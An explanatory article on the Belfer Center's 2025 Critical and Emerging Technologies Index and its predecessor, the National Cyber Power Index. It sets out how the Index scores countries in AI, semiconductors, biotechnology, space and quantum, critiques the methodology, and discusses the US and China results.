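# The Harvard Belfer Center's Critical and Emerging Technologies Index

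## What the Index is, who made it, and the cyber power ranking that came before

The Critical and Emerging Technologies Index ("the Index") ranks countries by their strength in artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors, biotechnology, space and quantum technology. The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research center at the Harvard Kennedy School, published it in June 2025. The Index covers 25 countries, plus a combined entry for Europe. The United States comes first in all five fields, and China comes second overall.

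The Index has three parts. The main report, *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), contains the findings and an annex on method and data. An online dashboard shows the scores and has sliders for changing how much each field, or each component within a field, counts toward the result. A set of reports covers individual countries in more depth. The parts do not always match. France is eighth in the main report's list of countries but ninth in its own country report (Belfer Center, *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025*, 2025). Counting Europe as an entry ahead of France would explain the difference, but the country report ranks France among 25 countries.

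### What a composite index is

The Index is a composite index, which combines many different measurements into a single score. Suppose a country files 10,000 semiconductor patents in a year and its AI companies raise $5 billion. Patents can't be added to dollars, so the makers of a composite index convert each figure to a common scale, such as one where the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. They then choose a weight for each measurement and take the weighted average.

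An index like this lets a reader compare countries at a glance, but the result depends on choices that the data cannot settle, such as which measurements to include and how much a patent should count against a dollar. Two teams with the same raw figures could reach different rankings. Many of the measurements are also proxies for things that can't be counted directly. The Index uses the number of AI publications, for example, as a proxy for a country's AI talent. Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge these limits, calling the weights of the five fields "provisional" and writing that the data do not amount to "a conclusive ranking of countries".

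### What the Index is meant to measure

The scores are meant to reflect national power, which Rosenbach and colleagues define as a nation's ability to secure its interests by controlling "resources, material, and ideas". They describe technological power as the part of this that comes from harnessing innovation and using new technologies to bring about change in the world.

The scores do not fully measure what this definition describes. The definition concerns what a state can achieve through things it controls, but the scores mostly count things located in a country. Private investment in AI companies raises a country's AI score whether or not its government has any control over the money. The definition also covers the use of technology, while many of the measurements concern research and invention, such as papers, patents and notable AI models. In an endnote, Rosenbach and colleagues distinguish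 innovation from application and diffusion (the spread of a technology through an economy), and say that a fuller treatment is beyond the project's scope. There they cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that diffusion matters more than invention in the contest between the United States and China. If Ding is right, an index weighted toward invention could miss much of what decides that contest.

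Rosenbach and colleagues built the Index in response to news headlines that make sweeping claims, such as that China has far surpassed the United States in advanced technology. They found little data for checking such claims across several fields at once. They name three notable efforts: the Critical Technology Tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the Asia Power Index from the Lowy Institute, and the AI Index report that Stanford University publishes each year. The gap they describe is fairly narrow, since they say the Australian tracker already features all five fields and the Lowy index has proxies for four of them. The Index adds a single adjustable score that combines research output with money, industrial capacity and policy.

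To choose the five fields, the team drew on a White House list of critical and emerging technologies, updated in 2024. It chose the 25 countries that it thought "best illuminate" the role of these technologies in geopolitics. None is in Africa, and Brazil is the only one in South or Central America. "Europe" is the sum of seven countries: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. It includes two countries outside the European Union and leaves out most of the Union's members.

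### The authors

Ten people wrote the report within the Belfer Center's Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program. Eric Rosenbach directs the program and is a senior lecturer at the Kennedy School. He was chief of staff of the US Department of Defense from 2015 to 2017 and an assistant secretary of defense before that. Eleanor Crane, a visiting fellow at the center, works on quantum computing as an assistant professor at King's College London.

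Most of the others were early in their careers. Lea Baltussen, Ethan Kessler, Lukasz Kolodziej and Cynthia Tong had recently finished master's degrees in public policy or public administration. Alexandre Meyer graduated from Harvard in 2024 after working in the technology industry and the public sector. Ethan Lee and Britney Tran were research assistants at the center, and Delaney Wehn worked at the US State Department. The team's background is mainly in policy. Of the ten biographies in the report, only Crane's lists an academic post in one of the five fields. This matters somewhat because the weights depend partly on the team's judgment of what matters in each technology. The team also consulted experts inside and outside the center, and it thanks several by name.

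### The National Cyber Power Index

The Belfer Center had already published a ranking of this general kind in a narrower field. Its National Cyber Power Index (NCPI) compares 30 countries by how far they pursue national goals through computer networks, and how well equipped they are to do so. Voo, Hemani and colleagues (2020), in *National Cyber Power Index 2020*, produced the first edition at the center's China Cyber Policy Initiative. They objected to the common habit of equating cyber power with destructive attacks, and identified seven objectives that states pursue by cyber means:

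- monitoring groups at home
- strengthening national cyber defenses
- controlling the information environment
- collecting foreign intelligence
- building up domestic industry, by legal or illegal means
- destroying or disabling an adversary's infrastructure
- shaping international norms and technical standards

Each country gets two scores for each objective. The capability score averages indicators such as the number of large technology firms, the size of military cyber units and the rate at which malware infects computers. Many of the 27 indicators count toward more than one objective. The intent score shows how seriously a government appears to pursue the objective. Half of it comes from published strategies, official statements and similar evidence. The other half comes from cyber operations that outside observers have attributed to the state, and a single attributed operation earns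 full marks for the objective it served.

Voo and colleagues then multiply the two scores for each objective and add up the products:

NCPI score = sum over all objectives of (capability × intent)

A country with a capability of 60 out of 100 for intelligence collection and an intent of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 would score 30 for that objective. With an intent of 0.1, the same country would score 6. Intent works as a weight on capability, so a country with no intent to pursue an objective scores nothing for it, however capable it is.

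Multiplying capability by intent greatly changed the rankings. The top five in 2020 were the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Russia and the Netherlands. Russia ranked tenth on capability, but a high intent score lifted it to fourth overall. Singapore ranked seventh on capability but eighteenth overall because its intent score was among the lowest.

The scoring method puts countries that hide their cyber operations well at a disadvantage. Having at least one attributed operation raises a country's intent score, the number of them raises its capability score, and the two scores are then multiplied. Israel came eleventh in 2020, far below its usual reputation. Voo and colleagues called its low capability scores an anomaly and pointed to the secrecy of much of its cyber program. For North Korea, there was so little reliable data that the team asked experts to estimate its capabilities.

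The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Ranking National Cyber Power* (2020), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, that people "could—and should—argue about the criteria and the methodology", but he was glad that someone had started the conversation. He later gave feedback on drafts of the second edition.

*National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022) kept the formula and the 30 countries. It raised the number of capability indicators to 29 and added an eighth objective, amassing wealth by cyber means, which the team had left out in 2020 for lack of data. The data were still thin, and capability for this objective was measured by a single indicator, the number of reported attacks with a financial motive. Only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran scored anything. Voo and colleagues found it odd that Russia, home to several well-known ransomware groups, scored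 nothing.

The top five in 2022 were the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and Australia. Vietnam climbed from twentieth to eighth. According to Voo and colleagues, its capability had stayed level, but its rank on intent had risen from sixteenth to third. In a note to readers, Rosenbach warned against treating the change between editions as a trend, since a country could drop simply because more information had come out about others.

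### How the two designs compare

Rosenbach is the only person with a documented role in both projects. The first NCPI acknowledges Rosenbach's guidance, and each edition opens with a note Rosenbach wrote as the center's co-director. In the 2020 note, Rosenbach described power "in its most traditional form" as a nation's ability to achieve its objectives, which is close to the definition in the Index five years later.

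Beyond this, there is little evidence that the Index developed directly from the NCPI. None of the Index's ten authors co-wrote the NCPI. Rosenbach and colleagues call the Index "inaugural", omit the NCPI from their list of earlier efforts, and cite it in none of their 135 endnotes. For their method, they refer readers to general handbooks on composite indices from the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They do not describe the Index as a successor to the NCPI, and it is safest to treat the two as separate projects from the same center.

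| | National Cyber Power Index | Critical and Emerging Technologies Index |
|---|---|---|
| Editions | 2020 and 2022 | 2025 |
| Countries | 30 | 25, plus a European aggregate |
| Subject | Seven, later eight, objectives pursued by cyber means | Five fields of technology |
| What it scores | Capability and intent | Capability |
| How scores combine | Capability times intent, summed over objectives | Weighted average of components, then of fields |
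| Weights | Set by each country's intent score | Set by the authors, adjustable by the reader |

The Index and NCPI teams both relied mainly on public data, estimated missing figures, and rescaled each measurement so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Of the 25 countries in the Index, all but Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates were also in the NCPI.

The largest difference is that the Index has no intent score, so a country gets full credit for what it has, whatever its government means to do with it. Some evidence of government plans does count, such as having a national semiconductor strategy, but it adds only a little to a country's total. In the NCPI, a low intent score lowers every score it applies to. Leaving out intent makes the Index simpler, and its authors don't have to guess at secret aims. It also means the Index measures potential more than power, because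 its authors define power in terms of achieving national interests.

The Index also has no cyber field, so it does not update the NCPI's results. A reader who wants the center's view of cyber power has to use the 2022 NCPI. S&P Global (2022) described the NCPI as a biennial report, but no edition appears to have followed the second.

The adjustable weights are an improvement for readers who disagree with the defaults. Someone who thinks 35 percent is too much for semiconductors can lower it and see how the ranking changes. But changing the weights doesn't change the underlying measurements, so if publications are a poor proxy for talent, adjusting their weight won't fix that.

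### Uptake and later editions

The press covered the Index within weeks. In the technology trade press, Chuang and Kuo used it as the starting point for a commentary on the United States and China, *Global tech showdown post-tariffs shines spotlight on US-China rivalry*. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore ran an article introducing it, written from inside the Harvard team, and the magazine Chronicle India summarized its weights and rankings in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*.

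Some of this coverage overstates what the Index shows. The summary of Fair Observer's *Geopolitics by Design* (2025) credits it with revealing that firms treat chips, data and DNA as strategic assets, but the Index scores countries and does not measure how firms think about their assets. The Belfer Center lists the Index under its impact in 2025. Evidence that a government has used the scores to make a decision would be a stronger sign of influence, but none has come to light.

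Rosenbach and colleagues wrote that users could follow changes over time as new data were added to the Index, and that they aimed to include more countries from Africa and from South and Central America. As of December 2026 there is no sign of a second edition or a data update, and the Belfer Center's page for the Index still presents the June 2025 edition. Most of the data in that edition are from 2023.

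## How the scores are calculated

The Index scores countries in five fields of technology, which Rosenbach and colleagues call sectors. Each sector has eight to ten pillars, such as Human Capital or Computing Power, and each pillar has one or more sub-metrics, which are raw measurements such as a count of patents. The team rescaled the sub-metrics and combined them into pillar scores. It then took a weighted average of the pillars to score each sector, and a weighted average of the sectors to get a country's final score.

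### The five sectors

To choose its sectors, the team drew on a White House list, the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024). Experts from 18 federal departments, agencies and offices drew up the list to inform work on national security. The Index uses five of the list's 18 technology areas, omitting others such as hypersonics, clean energy and advanced manufacturing. The Council warned against reading the list as a set of priorities for policy or funding, so it isn't a basis for deciding which five areas matter most. To explain their choice, Rosenbach and colleagues argue that progress in these five sectors helps drive progress in others, and they note that many other governments have published lists with similar entries.

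The White House has since revised the list. The new version, in its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026), has 14 areas. It no longer includes gas turbine engines, batteries or augmented reality, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*. All five of the Index's sectors remain on the list, so the revision is no reason to drop any of them.

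### Pillars and raw data

Every sector in the Index has the pillars Economic Resources, Human Capital and Global Player (a country's role in international bodies and agreements). Other pillars are specific to one sector, such as Domestic Launch Capability in space.

The main report gives the total as 48 pillars, but its annex lists only 44: eight for AI, nine for biotechnology, nine for semiconductors, ten for space and eight for quantum. Rosenbach and colleagues don't explain the difference. The weights in the annex add up to 100 percent within every sector, so four pillars are unlikely to be missing. The 48 may be left over from an earlier draft.

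The pillar scores are based on more than 3,375 data points, or about 135 for each of the 25 countries. Most are from 2023, and the team used the latest available figure when there was none for that year. Many come from other organizations' rankings and databases. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Critical Technology Tracker, for example, is a source for the Human Capital pillar in four of the five sectors and for three more pillars in quantum. Agreement between the Index and the tracker is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies.

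### Rescaling the data

The method that puts every measurement on a scale from 0 to 1 is called min–max normalization:

normalized score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Rosenbach and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary country's Human Capital pillar in biotechnology, which has two sub-metrics. The first is the average number of high-quality papers across five research areas. The country has 150 and the leading country has 2,374.1. The lowest value is 0, so the score is 150 ÷ 2,374.1, or 0.063. The second is the number of people who work for the top 2,500 pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. The country has 10,000 and the leader has 814,408, so the score is 0.012.

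The average of the two scores is 0.038. The highest average of any country is 0.93, so the team rescales the scores once more to give that country a 1, and the imaginary country gets 0.041.

### Weighting the pillars

The next step turns pillar scores into a sector score out of 100:

sector score = 100 × sum over all pillars of (pillar weight × pillar score)

The table shows all eight AI pillars. The last two columns follow the main report's example of another imaginary country.

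| AI pillar | Weight | Sub-metrics | Example score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Resources | 20% | Private funding for AI | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Human Capital | 20% | Number of AI publications | 0.07 | 1.40 |
| Algorithms | 15% | Number of notable machine-learning models | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Computing Power | 15% | Number of ranked supercomputers | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Data | 15% | Number of internet users; broadband per capita | 0.05 | 0.75 |
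| Accuracy of Top Models | 10% | How often the country's top models beat others on a set of tests, added up across models | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Global Player | 2.5% | Part in AI summits, safety commitments and leadership of global initiatives | 0.54 | 1.35 |
| Regulatory | 2.5% | Number of AI-related bills passed into law, 2016–2023 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **6.10** |

For Economic Resources, the calculation is 0.03 × 0.20 × 100 = 0.60 points. The country's total across all eight pillars is 6.10 out of 100.

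Rosenbach and colleagues used only measurements for which they assumed that higher values were better. This assumption is doubtful for the Regulatory pillar, where a law that restricts AI companies adds as much to the score as one that helps them. The team itself writes that European data protection rules complicate the training of large models.

The heaviest pillars in the other four sectors are as follows.

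| Sector | Heaviest pillar | Weight in sector | Sub-metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Chip Design and Tools | 32.5% | Market share in several kinds of chip design, in design software and in licensed design components |
| Biotechnology | Human Capital | 25% | High-quality papers; employees of top companies |
| Space | Security | 15% | Anti-satellite, laser and jamming capabilities; military satellites |
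| | Economic Resources | 15% | Public and private funding |
| | Human Capital | 15% | High-quality papers on launch systems; space agency staff |
| Quantum | Economic Resources | 20% | Public and private funding |

Semiconductors also have the largest sector weight, 35 percent. Chip Design and Tools therefore makes up 11.4 percent of the whole Index (0.325 × 0.35), more than twice the weight of the entire quantum sector.

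### Weighting the sectors

The final score is a weighted sum of the five sector scores:

Index score = sum over all sectors of (sector weight × sector score)

In the main report's example, a country scores 8.20 in semiconductors, 5.00 in biotechnology, 4.50 in space, 3.75 in AI and 3.70 in quantum, for an overall score of 5.67.

To set the sector weights, the team rated each sector from 1 to 5 on six criteria, multiplied each rating by the criterion's weight, and added up the results. The criteria include systemic leverage (how much a sector enables advances in other sectors), dual-use potential (current defense applications), and time to maturity (whether a technology is delivering results now or will be soon).

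| Criterion | Weight | Semiconductors | AI | Biotechnology | Space | Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical significance | 30% | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic leverage | 25% | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution to GDP | 15% | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Dual-use potential | 10% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Supply-chain risk | 10% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Time to maturity | 10% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
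| **Raw sum** | | **5.00** | **3.65** | **3.20** | **2.30** | **1.00** |
| Share of total (15.15) | | 33.0% | 24.1% | 21.1% | 15.2% | 6.6% |
| **Final weight** | | **35%** | **25%** | **20%** | **15%** | **5%** |

The final weights are the shares rounded to the nearest 5 percent. The main report gives quantum's share as 6.8 percent, but 1.00 ÷ 15.15 is 6.6 percent. Both figures round to 5 percent. Rounding affects quantum most, reducing its share by about a quarter.

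The main report lists these ratings without explaining them, and some seem to conflict with its text. Space gets only a 2 for dual-use potential, although Rosenbach and colleagues write that the United States relies heavily on space systems for military operations. AI gets a 2 for time to maturity, although they write that it is already boosting productivity.

If AI got the highest rating, 5, on every criterion, as semiconductors do, its raw sum would rise to 5.00 and the total to 16.50. (This calculation is new and does not come from the main report.) AI and semiconductors would then have 30.3 percent each, biotechnology 19.4 percent, space 13.9 percent and quantum 6.1 percent. Rounding as before gives weights of 30, 30, 20, 15 and 5 percent. AI's weight would rise by only five percentage points, and semiconductors' would fall by five. A reader who thinks AI deserves half the total couldn't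 reach that weight by changing AI's ratings alone, and would have to set it directly with the dashboard's sliders.

### What the design favors

Large countries do well because most of the sub-metrics are totals. If two countries publish the same number of AI papers per person, but one has ten times the population, it has ten times as many papers. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), one of the guides the Index team cites, recommends dividing by population, income or another measure of size to compare small and large countries fairly. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which the handbook uses as its running example, counts patents per person.

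Rosenbach and colleagues deliberately score countries on totals. They count funding in dollars rather than as a share of GDP to capture a country's actual capacity. On AI talent, they argue that a larger pool of skilled people makes breakthroughs and new companies more likely. Using totals is reasonable for an index of national power, since a small country with excellent researchers may still be unable to build a chip industry. But a low score is not evidence of poor policy or poor research, since Singapore could be making better use of its people than India and still score lower.

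The index does not make this choice consistently. One of the two sub-metrics for semiconductor talent is a proportion, the share of papers among the top 10 percent. For Europe, the team averages this share across the seven countries instead of adding it up, so weaker members can lower Europe's score.

Many of the sub-metrics also correlate strongly with GDP per capita. Rosenbach and colleagues accept this because they think economic strength and technological capability are really linked. They cite research on two centuries of great-power conflict, in which GDP and GDP per capita together predicted outcomes better than GDP alone. This research is evidence that wealth matters for power, but it doesn't show that the Index adds much information beyond GDP figures. The OECD also warns of double counting, where something measured by two indicators gets the weight of both. Rosenbach and colleagues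 write that they chose indicators covering distinct dimensions, but they publish no correlations that would let a reader check this.

When one country is far ahead on a measurement, min–max normalization also squeezes the other countries together near zero. In the biotechnology example, a country with 10,000 employees scores 0.012, and one with 50,000 would score only 0.061, because the leader has more than 800,000. The OECD notes that extreme values can distort scores in this way, and advises transforming very uneven data before normalizing it. A common method is to take logarithms, so that each tenfold increase counts equally. With 1 added to every count to allow for zeros, this would give the country with 10,000 employees a score of about 0.68.

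Compression changes how much each pillar contributes to a country's score. In the AI example, Global Player has a weight of only 2.5 percent but supplies 1.35 of the country's 6.10 points, or 22 percent. That is more than twice as many points as Economic Resources supplies, though Economic Resources has eight times the weight. The country is far behind the leader on money, papers and models, but about halfway up the scale on international engagement, where joining a summit takes few resources. Yes-or-no measurements have a similar effect. A country with a national semiconductor program gets the full 2.5 points for the Regulatory pillar in that sector, which matters much more to a country whose semiconductor score would otherwise be close to zero than to the United States.

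Because the scores are sums, strength in one pillar can make up for weakness in another. Chip Design and Tools has a weight of 32.5 percent and Equipment has 7.5 percent, so a country with no chipmaking equipment industry could make up the whole loss by raising its design score by 0.23. But a country that can't buy or build the equipment can't make advanced chips, however good its designers are. Rosenbach and colleagues discuss these chokepoints at length, but a weighted sum can't represent them. The OECD describes alternatives, including multiplying scores instead of adding them, which makes a very low score harder to offset.

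### How the team filled gaps

The team used regression to estimate missing figures from other data, including GDP, GDP per capita and population. This step is known as imputation.

Such an estimate is roughly what one would expect of a country of that size and wealth, so it hides any unusual strength or weakness. Imputing values this way also strengthens the correlation with GDP per capita. The OECD recommends publishing a measure of each estimate's reliability, but the main report gives neither the number of estimated data points nor their uncertainty. Most imputation methods also assume that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself, which is a poor assumption for a country that keeps a large military program secret.

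The team had no reliable figures for public biotechnology funding in Brazil, Iran or Ukraine. It first calculated a likely range from each country's scores on other pillars, such as Human Capital. Belfer Center experts then adjusted the result using what they knew of the country's budget priorities. The experts' adjustment may have added information, but the starting range did not, because the other pillars already counted toward the country's score.

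Some gaps called for more improvised solutions:

- China had announced $15.3 billion in quantum funding for 2021–2025. The team counted $9 billion of it, for the years up to 2023, without knowing how much China had actually spent.
- Alphabet, IBM and Intel don't report what they spend on quantum technology, so the team estimated it from outside figures for the cost of building and running quantum computers.
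- Australia and Ukraine have launch sites but launched nothing into orbit in 2023. The team credited each with the average number of launches that year, leaving the United States, Russia and China out of the average. It says this did not affect the final ranking.

Rosenbach and colleagues also left some quantum funding figures at zero where a government discloses little. They warn that a low score there may reflect secrecy more than a lack of activity.

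Singapore is the clearest case of a gap the team could not fill. Its chip factories account for roughly 10 percent of the world's semiconductor exports by value, yet it gets no credit for making, assembling or testing chips. The main source for these pillars, a 2024 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, groups Singapore with many other countries under "Other". For some European countries, the team worked out a share from the revenues of companies headquartered there. This didn't work for Singapore's factories, because foreign companies such as Micron and GlobalFoundries own them. The team searched the companies' financial filings, but none listed capital spending for Singapore separately.

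Within semiconductors, Manufacturing and Fabrication has a weight of 10 percent and Assembly and Testing has 2.5 percent. If Singapore scored even 0.25 on Manufacturing and Fabrication, its semiconductor score would rise by 2.5 points and its overall score by about 0.9.

The gap depends on how factories are assigned to countries. A factory in Singapore that belongs to an American company could count toward either country. Counting by location makes sense if the concern is access to chips in a war, while counting by headquarters makes sense if the company's know-how is the most valuable asset. The Index uses location for some parts of the supply chain and headquarters for others, and Rosenbach and colleagues hope that better data will let future editions test both.

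### Was there a sensitivity analysis?

The OECD sets out ten steps for building a composite index, and the Index follows several of them well. It breaks its scores down by pillar, names its sources, and explains many of its compromises in detail. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" and asks mainly that the people who set them be open about it. The table of ratings above meets that standard, although it doesn't give reasons for each rating.

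The most important missing step is a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the results change with different weights, normalization methods and estimates for missing data. A team might recalculate the ranking thousands of times, varying these choices, and report a range of likely ranks for each country. A reader could then tell whether the country in eighth place is clearly ahead of the one in ninth.

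The main report contains no such analysis. The closest it comes is an endnote warning that small changes to the pillar weights can put China ahead of the United States in biotechnology. The dashboard's sliders are no substitute because they don't change the normalization method, the imputed values or the decision to add scores. The main report also doesn't include an outside audit, although it cites one that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre carried out on a different ranking, the Global Innovation Index.

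## What the Index finds about the United States, China and the rest

The United States has the highest overall score and China the second highest, with every other country well behind. Rosenbach and colleagues present the scores as bar charts without figures, but they write that Europe's combined score is about half the American score and two-thirds of the Chinese one. China's score is therefore about three-quarters of the American score (0.50 ÷ 0.67 = 0.75), give or take several percentage points, since both ratios are approximate.

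Japan has about half the strength of the United States or China in quantum technology, but there is no such ratio for its overall score. The exam-preparation site GS Times, in its summary of the Index by Rosenbach and colleagues, gives India an overall score of 15.2. That figure is secondhand, but India ranks ninth of 25 countries, which suggests that scores are low outside the top few.

| | Rank without Europe | Rank with Europe |
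|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 |
| Europe | – | 3 |
| Japan | 3 | 4 |
| South Korea | 4 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 6 |
| Germany | 6 | 7 |
| Taiwan | 7 | 8 |
| France | 8 | 9 |
| India | 9 | 10 |
| Russia | 10 | 11 |

Without Europe in the count, Canada and Australia are 11th and 12th, ahead of Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Singapore is 16th, followed by Brazil, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and New Zealand. The bottom five are Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Ukraine and, in last place, North Korea.

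Published ranks differ depending on whether Europe is counted, as the two columns show. The main report's list of countries leaves Europe out. The Belfer Center reports on France and South Korea include it, which makes France ninth and South Korea fifth instead of fourth. The report on France describes the country as ninth of 25 countries, but it also mentions "26 studied countries and regional blocs", and the 26th can only be Europe. The coaching site StudyIQ, summarizing Rosenbach and colleagues, lists Europe third and therefore India tenth.

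The French report may not always include Europe in its rankings. It ranks France fifth in space, but the main report ranks Europe fourth and India fifth, so France can be fifth only if the ranking excludes Europe. The French report also ranks France both sixth and seventh in quantum.

South Korea's overall rank shows how much the Index's semiconductor weight matters. The country ranks fifth in semiconductors but only ninth in AI and tenth in biotechnology, according to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Ranks 5th in Semiconductors, 9th in AI*. Its overall rank is far above its 2023 GDP rank of 14th, so the Index does not simply rank countries by the size of their economies.

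### The United States and China, sector by sector

The table lists the pillars that Rosenbach and colleagues single out as each country's strengths. The percentages are those pillars' combined weight in the sector score, calculated for this report from the weights in their annex.

| Sector | Main US strengths | Main Chinese strengths |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Economic Resources, Computing Power, Algorithms, Accuracy of Top Models (60%) | Human Capital, Data (35%) |
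| Semiconductors | Chip Design and Tools, Equipment (40%) | Economic Resources, Manufacturing and Fabrication, Assembly and Testing (32.5%) |
| Biotechnology | Genetic Engineering, Vaccine Research, Agricultural Technology, Security (40%) | Human Capital, Pharmaceutical Production (45%) |
| Quantum | None named | Quantum Sensing, Quantum Communications (30%) |
| Space | Economic Resources, Human Capital, Telecommunications, Science and Exploration (50%) | None named |

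The United States has a large lead in AI. It is ahead on private funding, supercomputers and notable models, and its models do best in tests, with France and China well behind. China leads on data and publishes the most AI papers, followed by Europe and then the United States. Because China's state-backed funds mix public and outside money, the team added $2.16 billion from them to China's venture capital total, but the United States still had a sizable lead in funding.

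Rosenbach and colleagues describe China and Europe as "roughly tied" in AI, which is hard to reconcile with their pillar results. China leads Europe on papers, data and funding, which account for 55 percent of the sector score, and the two are similar on computing power and algorithms. To tie, Europe would have to make up nearly all the difference in the remaining 15 percent. The phrase may mean only that China is much closer to Europe than to the United States.

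**Semiconductors.** No country controls the whole supply chain for advanced chips. The United States is strongest in chip design, the most heavily weighted pillar, and in chipmaking equipment. China leads in funding (subsidies plus industry revenue), factory capacity, and the assembly and testing of finished chips.

The Index counts capacity for simple car chips the same as capacity for the latest AI chips, so China's lead in factory capacity does not mean it makes the best chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 70 to 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and Rosenbach and colleagues think China will find it extremely hard to overtake Taiwan and South Korea in making them. They hope future data will separate advanced chips from older types. They also warn US export controls give Chinese companies a reason to play down their progress, so outsiders may underestimate it.

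**Biotechnology** is the closest contest. The United States leads China narrowly, even though China's main strengths carry slightly more weight than the American ones. This must be because the United States has larger margins where it leads, or because it gains ground in pillars that the table leaves out, such as funding.

Some of these pillars are weak proxies. Rosenbach and colleagues attribute China's dominance in pharmaceutical production to public investment and state-backed manufacturing, but the Pharmaceutical Production pillar counts patents rather than output. The narrow US lead depends partly on data from the pandemic, because Vaccine Research partly counts COVID-19 vaccines and Security uses ratings from 2021. Together these two pillars make up 20 percent of the sector.

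**Quantum.** The United States leads overall, but China has a substantial edge in sensing and communications. Rosenbach and colleagues attribute this edge to China's large research output in both areas and its successful test of quantum communication in orbit.

The United States and China are close on funding, the most heavily weighted pillar. American public and private investment from 2008 to 2023 came to about $9.4 billion. China's public funding alone comes to about $9 billion, but the team estimated that figure from an announced budget, so it is uncertain which country is ahead. Both sums are small compared with the $52 billion the US CHIPS Act set aside for semiconductors.

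**Space.** The United States has a clear lead over China, and Russia is third, largely because of its Soviet-era systems. Partnerships with private companies have let the United States launch more often, carry more and spend less per mission.

Rosenbach and colleagues add that Chinese and Russian anti-satellite weapons offset this lead, because the American military and economy depend so heavily on satellites. The scores do not reflect this dependence. A country's score on the Security pillar rises with its anti-satellite weapons and with every military satellite it has, so launching more satellites raises the US score even if it gives an enemy more to attack.

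### How firm is the order?

A country that leads in all five sectors stays first whatever weights a reader gives them. Its overall lead is a weighted average of its sector leads:

overall US lead = sum over all sectors of (sector weight × US lead in that sector)

If every sector lead is positive, the average must be positive too. Suppose the United States led China by 20 points in AI, 15 in semiconductors, 2 in biotechnology, 30 in space and 5 in quantum. (These figures are invented.) With the default weights, the overall lead would be:

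(0.25 × 20) + (0.35 × 15) + (0.20 × 2) + (0.15 × 30) + (0.05 × 5) = 15.4 points

A reader who gave biotechnology all the weight could shrink the lead to 2 points but could not remove it.

Only changing the weights within a sector can put China first, because China leads in some pillars. Suppose that, on the pillars' scale of 0 to 1, the United States leads by 0.3 in vaccine research and China leads by 0.2 in human capital. Moving five percentage points of weight from vaccine research to human capital would shift the biotechnology result toward China by 2.5 points (5 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.2), enough to overturn a 2-point American lead. Rosenbach and colleagues concede that small adjustments of this kind put China ahead in biotechnology.

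If China took a 3-point lead in biotechnology in the invented example, the overall US lead would fall only from 15.4 to 14.4 points. China would come first overall only if it led biotechnology by more than 75 points, or if a reader raised that sector's weight above 86 percent. These thresholds depend on the invented figures, but the real gap is about a quarter of the US score, far too large for a small change in one sector to close.

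So the US lead in biotechnology is fragile, but its overall lead is fairly secure, at least against changes in the weights. China's second place is also secure against Europe, which trails it in every sector. Europe's third place is less secure because it trails Japan in semiconductors, and giving that sector enough weight would put Japan third.

### Is China closing the gap?

Rosenbach and colleagues write that China is "steadily closing the gap" in multiple sectors. Rosenbach and Giannone use stronger wording in *US, China and Europe*, their article for Il Sole 24 Ore, where they write that China is "rapidly closing the gap". The scores alone can't support either claim, because they come from one edition based mainly on 2023 data, and a trend takes at least two measurements. A narrow gap in biotechnology, for example, could be shrinking, stable or growing.

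The evidence that China is catching up comes from outside the Index's scores. Rosenbach and colleagues cite a May 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article by Lingling Wei about a study that found China's "Made in China" industrial plan was narrowing the technology gap. They also cite two Chinese AI releases from 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, as signs that the American lead in AI is more vulnerable than people had assumed. Both came out after the period that most of the scores cover. This evidence makes the claim plausible, especially in AI, but it doesn't establish a trend in each sector.

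Other signs also pointed to Chinese momentum in biotechnology in 2025. 王, summarizing a CNBC report for the financial news site cnyes, describes Western drug companies spending billions of dollars on cancer drugs developed in China. The British company AstraZeneca also announced a $2.5 billion research center in Beijing. These deals are direct evidence that foreign companies value Chinese research. In April 2025, a US government commission on biotechnology warned that the United States might never catch up if China reached a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT first, and it called for at least $15 billion in US funding over five years.

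In the same coverage, 王 reports that Cynthia Tong, one of the Index's authors, attributed China's rise partly to more flexible regulation, which gets products to market sooner than the slower American approval process. This may well be true, but the Index doesn't measure how fast regulators approve drugs. Its Regulatory pillar for biotechnology rates the rules on gene editing and gene therapy, and makes up only 2.5 percent of the sector's score.

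### Why is the United States ahead?

Rosenbach and colleagues attribute the US lead mainly to decentralization. Government agencies, universities, start-ups and large companies can all pursue ideas and pool expertise without waiting for a central authority. They cite in support "The Strange Triumph of a Broken America", a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientist Michael Beckley.

The Index can't test this explanation because no pillar measures decentralization. The United States differs from China in other ways that could explain its lead, such as income per person and access to foreign technology. The Index also attributes some of China's gains to centralized planning, so centralization doesn't seem to be a handicap in every field.

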